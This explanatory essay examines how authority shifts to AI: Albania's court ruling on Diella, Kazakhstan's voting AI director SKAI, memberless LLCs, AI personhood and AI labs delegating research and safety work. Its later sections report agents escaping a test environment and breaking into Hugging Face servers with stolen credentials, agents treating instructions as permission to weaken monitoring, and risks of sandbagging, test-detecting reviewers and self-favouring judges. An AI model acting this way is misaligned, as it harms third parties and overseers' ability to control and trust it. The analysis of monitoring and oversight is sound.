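The court can review normative acts, which lay down general rules. It held that the provisions on Diella were not normative because they were addressed only to the newly appointed prime minister. They could affect his individual legal position but did not by themselves create any new power or structure.

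The court can also settle disputes between state bodies over which of them holds a power. The judges said that such a dispute can exist even if the bodies involved deny it, because it depends on the nature of the powers and the effect of one body's conduct on another's. But the 39 deputies were not a party to any such dispute and had not been directly harmed by one, so they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

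The last ground covers the eligibility and appointment of constitutional office-holders. The court said Diella was not an office-holder, whatever the decrees called it, so there was no appointment to check.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own. The court added that Diella was not a ministry either, since it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility. According to the headline of 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court found that the prime minister may create such a platform and that it exercises no public functions.

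Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional, which means they thought the court could review them.

The deputies complained that the president had given the prime minister an extra responsibility without any legal basis. The court replied that the provision affected only the prime minister. By the majority's reasoning, a president could add other responsibilities to the same office, one appointment decree at a time, and a fifth of parliament could not challenge any of them as a normative act.

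### A change with nobody to challenge it

The ruling protects formal authority, but effective authority can shift without any act the court can review. A procurement officer might approve Diella's top-ranked bid 400 times in a row and even stop reading the bids. A challenge would again fail on all three grounds. Her habit is not a normative act. No state body has lost a power on paper, and her ministry is happy with the arrangement because it saves time. Diella has not become an official, so nobody can question its eligibility.

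The court's principle that a tool cannot acquire a public power in law would not help much either. The principle is correct, but like the rule against driving without a licence, it does not establish what people do in practice. A government could even cite it as proof that Diella makes no decisions.

A company that lost a tender can still challenge its own loss before Albania's Public Procurement Commission and then in court. It could win if the ranking broke the tender's rules, but probably not just by showing that the officer relied on the ranking, because she signed the award and the law treats it as her decision. Australians who successfully challenged their Robodebt demands likewise had only their own debts cancelled.

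Anila Bisha, an actor, is suing the government for allegedly using her face and voice for Diella without permission, DW reports. She can claim that she was personally harmed, whereas a citizen who worries that officials have stopped thinking about tenders cannot.

Parliament could investigate how officials use Diella or pass laws about it. But Rama's Socialist Party has a majority there, and the decrees make him the person responsible. A majority that trusted him would have little reason to look for the problem.

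### A limit for later cases

On a more favourable reading, the court gave opponents of AI government most of what they needed. It could have dismissed the case on technical grounds alone, but it said that AI cannot take over public powers, even though Albania's prime minister had promised that an AI system would award all public contracts.

That principle could matter greatly if the government tried to write the promise into law. A statute that let Diella award tenders would set a general rule, making it a normative act that the court could review. The opposition has enough deputies to bring the case. Before copying Australia's provisions on decisions made by computer, Albania's parliament would have to explain how they fit with this ruling.

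The court has also said that using AI does not change who is accountable, so Rama can't defend a corrupt award by saying that Diella made it. If no official with the legal authority to do so approved an award, the losing company would have a strong argument that the award was invalid.

The same argument could hurt a company that won a contract. Suppose Diella sends the company an award letter, and the company hires staff and buys equipment. If the ministry later prefers another bidder, it could say that no official made the award. Australia's tax office used a similar argument to disown its letter to Pintarich.

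It is uncertain how much weight later judges will give the principle. The court could have rejected the request without it and never applied it to a real decision by Diella. The principle also concerns public powers, so it does not obviously apply to companies, such as the Kazakh one whose board includes an AI system with a vote. Still, I think the favourable reading is right about statutes and awards that openly put a machine in charge. The principle leaves a gap in the ordinary case, where an official signs the decision.

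### Whose decision is it?

Anca-Monica Ardeleanu, a legal scholar at the University of Bucharest, has proposed a theory for this ordinary case, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026). European administrative law assumes that officials make decisions, and Ardeleanu thinks this assumption is increasingly hard to maintain. But in her theory, an algorithm cannot hold authority in their place because it has no legal standing. The result is a hybrid in which officials and algorithms share authority.

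Ardeleanu distinguishes human, hybrid and algorithmic models by how much algorithms shape decisions. The analysis covers four dimensions of authority: legal, epistemic (concerning knowledge), discretionary, and accountability. Officials keep their legal authority to decide, but algorithms increasingly shape what those officials know and how they use their discretion. In a tender, the four dimensions might look like this.

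| Dimension | Question about a tender | Officer reads the bids | Officer signs the system's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Whose approval makes the award valid? | The officer's | The officer's |
| Epistemic | Who knows how the bids compare? | The officer | Anyone who can inspect the system's work |
| Discretionary | Who settles close calls? | The officer | Whoever set the criteria and configured the system |
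| Accountability | Who answers for a bad award? | The officer and her superiors | The same people, who may be unable to explain it |

The Constitutional Court's ruling deals with the first row and part of the last. Ardeleanu's theory adds to Aghion and Tirole's by separating knowledge from discretion, which different people can hold. In Albania, engineers at AKSHI might understand how Diella ranks bids, a ministry might choose the criteria, and Rama would answer for the result.

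The weakness is the idea that officials share authority with an algorithm. In the table, the discretion that the officer loses goes to other people. If a court accepted that part of a decision belonged to Diella, those people could blame a program that nobody can punish. The Constitutional Court avoids this by refusing to treat Diella as an official. It seems wise to keep that refusal while asking more questions about the people involved.

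English law suggests how a court could do so. In 1970 a judge quashed the British housing minister's refusal to let a company dig for gravel. The minister had followed a policy of refusing such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge held that this was unlawful because the power belonged to the housing minister, who had in effect let a colleague decide. An Albanian court could similarly ask whether a procurement officer used her own judgement, without having to decide what Diella is.

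The gravel company could prove its case because the housing minister had described his policy in the decision letter. A procurement officer who follows Diella has no reason to say so in writing, and her signature doesn't show how long she spent on the bids. The government could help show whether officers assess bids themselves by requiring them to record their own ranking before they see Diella's.

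## Kazakhstan: an AI system with a vote on a company board

Samruk-Kazyna, a Kazakh state fund, has had an AI system called SKAI on its board of directors since September 2025. The fund says SKAI can vote, whereas Albania's Diella has no legal powers of its own. Samruk-Kazyna controls Kazakhstan's railways, its electricity grid and many of its largest oil, gas and uranium companies. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the board.

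### What SKAI does on the board

The government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) on 26 September 2025, and the fund presented it to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in early October. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM. It analyses the fund's rules, the board's decisions since 2008 and other documents the fund has collected. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. The fund said SKAI would make its governance more transparent.

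SKAI first took part in a board meeting on 17 October. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) says that SKAI can make recommendations and decisions on every agenda item, but doesn't mention any decision it made that day. SKAI's only recorded contribution was a report on purchases from Kazakh producers, which had risen by 75% in a year, from 411 billion tenge to 721 billion.

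The fund also reports signing 7,227 contracts with 497 Kazakh producers in those nine months, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The earlier contract total is odd because it is lower than the number of producers, and the seventeenfold rise is even odder. A misprint or a new way of counting may explain the figures, but an independent director is supposed to question figures like these, and the fund's account doesn't mention anyone doing so.

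SKAI filled a vacancy on a board that then had seven members. In December the board grew to "eight people", including SKAI, according to KASE's stock exchange notice *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025). The fund had announced SKAI as an independent member, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* does not list it among the four independent directors.

Little is known about how SKAI has voted. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings between its election and the end of 2025, but doesn't show how any member voted. Outsiders can't tell whether SKAI has ever disagreed with the majority. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its directors' votes private, but the secrecy makes it hard to judge SKAI, which is meant to promote transparency.

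### Does the vote count in law?

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies seems to bar SKAI from being a director. Under that law, a director "may only be a natural person", meaning a human being (Ospanov, 2025, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a commentary from the law firm Unicase). A separate law governs the fund, but general company law still applies wherever the separate law doesn't provide otherwise.

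When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund cited a clause in its own law under which the board consists of the chair and the members the sole shareholder elects. Ospanov replies that this clause establishes who elects the directors but doesn't change the rule about who can be one. If the fund were right, the government could presumably also elect another company as a director, which ordinary Kazakh company law doesn't allow.

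Ospanov's reading is more natural, so SKAI's vote probably has no legal force, although no court appears to have ruled on it. The fund still treats it as a real vote. The government formally elected SKAI, the fund notified the stock exchange, and the fund's reports count SKAI as a board member.

Written votes raise a further problem, because Kazakh law bars directors from delegating their functions. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing without meeting. If an employee filled it in, a court might decide that the employee had exercised a director's vote. This question has almost certainly come up already. The board held only five meetings in person in 2025, so at least two of the seven after SKAI's election were written votes. SKAI took part in six of those seven, including at least one of the written votes.

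Few people could bring such a case. Ospanov writes that a director can challenge a decision if they were absent or voted against it, and a shareholder can if the decision breaks the law and harms the shareholder's or the company's interests. The fund's only shareholder is the government that elected SKAI. SKAI's vote would also rarely change the outcome. The board decides by simple majority, so if all seven people vote, SKAI can at most turn a four-to-three result into a tie. Still, the board approves bond issues and large acquisitions, and Ospanov advises investors to get written promises of compensation in case a court annuls a decision.

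The government elected SKAI to the board and could remove it just as easily. The board also has seven human members, most of whom were directors before SKAI was added.

### The chief executive's arrest

On 11 November 2026, anti-corruption officers from Kazakhstan's National Security Committee detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, who had called SKAI's appointment "a quantum leap". They also detained the head of the national railway company and several other people. The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna* reports that a court authorised pretrial detention for the two executives on 14 November. The authorities have not disclosed details of the alleged offence, and no court has found either man guilty.

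Bektenov promised stronger board oversight and better internal audits. On 1 December Tokayev appointed a new chief executive, Zhenis Kassymbek, and called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency", according to Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*. Officials have a month to propose reforms and until 31 March 2027 to assess the performance of the fund's managers. Tokayev's instructions for the overhaul still emphasise digitalisation and the adoption of AI, according to Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*.

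Too little is public to tell whether the arrests show that SKAI failed. The alleged offence may have happened before SKAI joined the board, or may never have come before the board. There is also no mention in the published accounts of SKAI helping to uncover anything.

An AI director like SKAI might not catch a dishonest executive, because it works from documents that people upload, and a bribe seldom appears in board papers. Managers prepare most of those papers for human directors too, but a human director can telephone a supplier or visit a building site. An AI system would be more useful against corruption if it received payment records directly from the banks and sent its warnings to outside auditors, which it could do without a seat on the board.

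### Who may be a director elsewhere

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. British law requires at least one director to be a natural person, but the others can be companies, because a company is a legal person. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be a director. Parliament voted in 2015 to restrict corporate directors, but ten years later the government had still not brought the restriction into force.

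Other companies that have brought AI into the boardroom have mostly avoided the problem by not giving it a vote. The Abu Dhabi company IHC made its system, Aiden Insight, a board observer. Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, says that in 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments, but legal writers have generally regarded VITAL as an observer too.

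A board can rely heavily on AI without appointing it as a director. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, reports from officers, or experts the company chose with reasonable care. Software might not count as an expert, since the statute refers to a "person", but an officer can include the software's analysis in a report.

Courts expect directors to inform themselves. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, who had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The next year Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies now do. Directors who read an AI system's report, ask a few questions and adopt its recommendation every time are probably complying with the law.

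British law comes closer to regulating whoever actually holds authority over a company. Directors must exercise independent judgement, and someone whose instructions they habitually follow can count as a "shadow director", with many of the same duties. But a shadow director must also be a person. If a board always followed an AI system, a court could perhaps treat whoever configured the system as a shadow director, though people who give advice in a professional capacity are exempt.

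### Four votes against four

Suppose a board has eight human directors and an AI system with the ninth vote. The humans split four to four on whether to buy a competitor, so the system's vote decides. If each human were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, such a tie would occur in

70 ÷ 256 ≈ 27%

of votes, because 70 of the 256 ways in which eight people can vote are ties. Real boards agree far more often. If each director supports a typical proposal with a probability of 90%, a tie happens less than once in 200 votes.

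A person in the ninth seat would have exactly the same voting power. But the chief executive may be able to try out a proposal on the system before the meeting. Suppose that any particular wording has a 10% chance of getting the system's vote. If the chief executive's staff try 20 wordings, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

They can then put that version to the board. A human director would notice if someone asked the same question 20 times. So when the board splits four to four, whoever has private access to the system, or whoever writes its instructions, may control the ninth vote. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people will set SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn what those prompts are.

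The system's influence also depends on how many directors trust it. If two of the eight always vote as it recommends, its recommendation settles three of the nine votes. It then determines the outcome whenever two, three or four of the other six directors are in favour. If those six are equally likely to vote either way, that happens 78% of the time.

If the system loses its vote but keeps the two loyal directors, its recommendation still determines the outcome 55% of the time when a proposal needs five votes out of eight. An adviser with no vote and two followers therefore has about twice the influence of a voting member whom nobody follows. A company could prevent the AI from breaking ties by requiring a majority of the human directors for every decision, but this would not reduce its influence over directors who follow it.

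At Samruk-Kazyna, AI is therefore more likely to gain authority through everyday advice than through SKAI's vote. The fund's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* says that it already operates more than 35 AI agents in areas such as finance, procurement and legal support, and that it aims to take up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years. That support could range from a summary that nobody reads to a recommendation that nobody questions, so the fund could reach its target without anyone knowing how much authority had shifted to AI.

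### A company with no members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could run a company by itself under existing US law. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible type of business whose owners are called members. An operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. The method has four steps:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
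2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers to the LLC the money, computers and intellectual property that the program needs.
4. The person resigns, and under the agreement the LLC continues without any members.

The LLC is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue. The program determines what the LLC does without ever becoming a legal person itself.

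The fourth step is the most doubtful, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern reads some of these rules as defaults that an operating agreement can override. If that reading failed, two LLCs could each become the other's only member, so that neither would be without a member.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that this stretches the statutes too far. Legislators wrote them for businesses that people own, and a court could reasonably conclude that an operating agreement can't stay in force once none of its parties remain. Bayern's argument remains untested, and a judge ruling on a real company with no members would have strong reasons to agree with Scherer.

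The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki takes the possibility seriously and thinks it is dangerous. According to Brensing's summary in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), LoPucki is concerned that such companies would help people evade responsibility, make crime easier and weaken democratic control. The usual deterrents would also work badly, because a court could seize the company's money but couldn't imprison anyone or ban a director from running another business.

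There are practical obstacles too. Banks ask who controls an account, and the US tax authority asks companies applying for a tax number to name a responsible individual. Brensing also mentions laws that make companies disclose the people who ultimately own or control them. The United States weakened this protection in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their owners under the federal law.

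If Bayern is right, a founder could lawfully and permanently give up control of a company in an afternoon. The loss would usually be small, since the founder could hand over only their own property. The risk to everyone else would grow if such companies made money and reinvested it for decades, with no owner to sell the business or close it.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

Brensing proposes giving AI systems a limited form of legal personhood. An AI system would run an operating company that may act only for a stated purpose. A holding company under human control would own the operating company and bear ultimate liability. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the European Union.

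The main argument for the design is that responsibility is already becoming hard to assign. When a self-driving car causes a crash, the manufacturer didn't program that decision and the owner wasn't driving. An operating company would give victims a definite defendant with assets a court could seize. Brensing points out that ordinary corporations are legal persons without being conscious, so the law could give an AI system a few rights and duties, and later take them back, without settling whether it has feelings.

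*It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood*, a 2025 opinion article in The Hill, argues that the real danger is AI systems quietly accumulating property, contracts and financial assets until people can't easily challenge their economic power. This could happen without any system escaping human control, much as in the gradual scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Critics also worry that companies would use AI persons to avoid paying for harm. Suppose an operating company with €25,000 causes €1 million of damage. A parent company doesn't normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts, but Brensing's design makes the holding company liable. If the holding company is also a limited company, though, victims can recover only what it owns. A guarantee from the people behind it would solve this, but then the victims would be relying on those people, and the AI system's personhood would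 add little. Compulsory insurance might be a better solution, and the law can already require the company operating the AI to buy it.

Brensing's claim that the arrangement is reversible is formally correct, because the holding company's owners could replace the AI system or close the operating company. But after some years, lock-in could make either step impractical, especially if the holding company had not kept people who could take over the business.

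Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. They reflect opposition to lawsuits on behalf of rivers and lakes as well as concern about AI. Supporters argue that such bans keep people answerable for what their machines do. Brensing would prefer legislatures to let AI systems earn more independence gradually, and warns that unregulated attempts like Bayern's could provoke a ban.

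The bans may not prevent Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is an ordinary LLC. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by forbidding AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers. That would stop an Ohio company from copying Samruk-Kazyna's appointment, but the company's directors could still adopt every recommendation an AI system gave them.

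## AI companies: delegating research and safety work to AI

An AI company can let AI systems do its research without a new law and usually without a board vote. Directors leave daily work to executives and managers, who can assign coding, experiments, model testing or the monitoring of other AI systems to an AI agent through an ordinary internal decision. Kazakh company law probably bars SKAI from being a director, but no similar rule stops an AI system from doing a researcher's job. Managers can take the work back the same way, but some of it is building and testing the next AI system, which may then take over more of the research.

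### How much of the work has moved

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. According to the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into production. Agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. Anthropic also reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but is still much worse than they are at choosing which goals to pursue.

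Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has argued that producing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. When code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it for each idea they test, and good ideas may be as rare as before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) was also sceptical of Anthropic's claims, and called it very unlikely that AI was helping as much as making every employee work four times faster would.

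### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Better evidence came in November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis. METR did not try out the unreleased models.

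METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The speed-up is a ratio of two slopes:

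speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before).

METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

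METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. AI working alone cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks, among other material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the redacted case is stronger than the published one. That is plausible, but the published evidence alone is much stronger for a speedup than for a doubling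 of speed.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. This may be the most serious gap for human control. The people checking the models are more likely to keep up if AI speeds up both kinds of work equally than if nearly all the extra effort goes into capability.

### What it would cost to stop

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much labour AI must be supplying. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

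A model improves when its developer trains it with more computing power or finds better methods. Suppose that better methods used to provide a share s of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve

1 + 1/s

times as fast as before. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so 2.5 to 3 times the output needs about 6 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises the figure to roughly 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

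The same model gives a rough estimate of how much progress would slow if people took the work back from AI. Without the tenfold labour, methods would improve about 3.2 times more slowly than they do now, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. Overall progress would fall to between 86% and 97% of its old pace.

Anthropic would therefore slow to about half its current speed, which is nearly as fast as it moved in early 2025. Few people outside the company would suffer, unlike at the benefits agency, because the slowdown would only delay its next model. But this calculation is only right if researchers can still do the work unaided. Where Claude has written most of the code, some of them would first have to learn how their own systems work.

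The company may also think it would lose too much by delegating less to AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's stock market filing, finds that the core business plan is to have AI develop better AI. On this reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this, and that it will not slow down alone. Competition is one of the argument's weaker premises when applied to a benefits agency, but it clearly applies here.

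### Good execution, doubtful judgement

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR is uncertain how closely the benchmark scores match broader real-world ability. A researcher who chooses good experiments and has a model carry them out could gain a lot, even if the model would make a poor colleague. Letting the model choose the experiments would be riskier, given the gap in judgement Anthropic reports.

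Managers may also get slanted advice if they ask AI to judge the results, because language models can favour their own output. Suppose a manager asks a model to compare 100 pieces of its own work with human versions, and the human version is better in 60 cases. The model correctly prefers its own version in 38 of the other 40 cases, but it also wrongly prefers its own version in 18 of the 60. It will therefore report that the AI did better in 56 cases, which gives the manager a reason to delegate more.

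### Thresholds that a company sets for itself

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. As Cotra explains, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and described it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from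 its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In an amended securities filing on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold. Anthropic attributed this to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to anything it had observed in current ones.

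Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected the data and decided when it had met the threshold. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026) argues that providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards by which others judge their systems. The European Union's AI Act, for example, relies on technical standards that the responsible bodies failed to finish by their original deadline. If no other test is available, a regulator may adopt the company's own.

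Outside evaluators have weakened that control but not ended it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. But when METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it used mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and the company could edit the published summary. Still, because Anthropic's policy defined a threshold in writing, critics such as Cotra could argue that the company had crossed it.

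### Who could order a reversal

Anthropic's board can tell managers to stop delegating work to AI, and can replace a chief executive who refuses. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Tsai (2026) notes in *Anthropic S-1*, a collection of press reports, that the seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

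OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025, with the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds the models.

| Body or policy | What it can do | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Direct the company and replace its chief executive | The trust elects a majority, and shareholders elect the rest |
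| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect most of Anthropic's directors | Shareholders, if the founders and employees vote together |
| Anthropic's co-founders | Cast 50.1% of shareholder votes on most other matters | Their control ends once fewer than three have remained in their holding company for 90 days |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Set Anthropic's thresholds and safeguards | Anthropic's board, which versions up to 2025 obliged to consult the trust |
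| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove the company's directors | Its own board, with notice to the attorneys general of major changes |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt a model's release | The foundation's board, within the agreements with the attorneys general |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Set OpenAI's thresholds and safeguards | OpenAI |

In principle, people could reverse the delegation at either company in a day. But management needs no outside approval to delegate the work, so a director who wants to object must first find out that it is happening. A power to halt releases is also poorly suited to stopping the delegation, because a company can use a model to help build its successor for months before releasing that model, or without ever releasing it.

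A board's formal authority may give it little real power, as OpenAI's directors found in November 2023 when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but the company could not function without its staff.

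Delegating research to AI would weaken employees' leverage over their company. A board could then dismiss a popular chief executive without fearing a walkout. A chief executive could also ignore employees who threatened to leave over safety, much as a government that no longer needed soldiers could ignore a mutiny.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter addressed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups.

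In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

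OpenAI disputes this. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, which it called a "significant breach of trust". It hasn't said publicly what the researchers shared.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. A company that gives outside evaluators access needs rules about what staff may tell them, and enforcing those rules is not in itself an attack on safety work. But the effect on the remaining staff depends on what they think happened. The three researchers fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. In Granovetter's model, such fear would raise each person's threshold for objecting.

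The law offers limited help. Since January 2026 California has protected certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, or to people inside the company with power over the problem. That protection doesn't cover reports to METR, which is an outside organisation. METR also depends on the companies' goodwill, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

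### Handing over safety work on purpose

Many safety researchers want to delegate more of their own work to AI. In 2023 OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would study how to make other AI systems do what people intend. The team behind the plan broke up the following year, but safety researchers are still interested in the idea.

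The main argument for delegating safety work to AI is that safety research must keep pace with the development of more capable models. If AI gives the people building those models ten times the labour, and safety researchers refuse the same help, the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about them will widen. A company may also have far more AI agents than employees, and only software can read everything the agents do. Delegating other work but not safety work would therefore not preserve human control for long.

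*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) supports automating this work but describes ways it could fail. People may be unable to evaluate the results. It is fairly easy to check an experiment that reduces a model's error rate, but harder to check an argument that a future system will stay honest when nobody can supervise it. The AI doing the research may also be untrustworthy, and may do poor work on purpose or leave flaws in the safeguards for its successor. Supporters therefore want evidence about the system's motives as well as its competence before they rely on it. Bentham's Bulldog similarly wants AI systems to be aligned, coherent and well tested before any wider handover.

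Current systems don't meet that standard. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified the fixes. OpenAI has also reported that some agents read routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring.

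Companies can still delegate parts of the work under supervision. A common proposal is to use an older, weaker model they trust to monitor a newer one they don't. If they use several monitors, these need to differ from each other and from the model they watch. Two monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still miss 10% if the second is a copy of the first.

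A company can also plant known flaws in research or code and count how many the AI reviewer finds. If the reviewer catches 95 of 100, managers have some reason to trust it with similar work. A reviewer that detects the test might review carefully only during tests, so the planted flaws have to look like ordinary mistakes. Someone also has to invent new flaws as the reviewer improves. If that person asks the same AI system for suggestions, the company will be testing the system only on flaws it can already describe.

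## How delegated authority stays revocable, and the signs that it no longer is

Most rich democracies let a central bank set interest rates, even though these rates affect nearly every household. Politicians delegated this power because they are tempted to cut rates before an election, which boosts the economy quickly but leaves the inflation to their successors. An independent bank can resist that temptation. Governments differ greatly in how easily they could take the power back.

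### Two central banks

The Bank of England Act 1998 gave decisions on interest rates to a committee of the Bank. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, sets the inflation target every year. According to a summary the Bank published at the time, the Chancellor also appointed four of the committee's nine members. Under section 19, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), the Treasury can give the Bank orders on monetary policy if it believes that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. It must consult the governor first. An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case.

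*Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), a legal history of these powers, recounts that members of parliament asked a minister which past events would have counted as extreme. She thought Britain's forced exit from the European exchange rate system in 1992 would not have qualified, but that the Gulf War might have, because of its effect on oil supplies.

The European Central Bank (ECB) does a similar job with much stronger legal protection. Article 130 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* forbids it to take instructions from any government. According to Central Banking's *Clipping central bankers' wings*, only a treaty revision with the consent of every member state can change that rule.

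| Question | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the inflation target? | The Chancellor | The bank itself |
| Who can give it orders on interest rates? | The Treasury, in extreme circumstances, for up to three months | Nobody |
| What would end its independence? | An ordinary act of Parliament | A treaty change that all member states accept |

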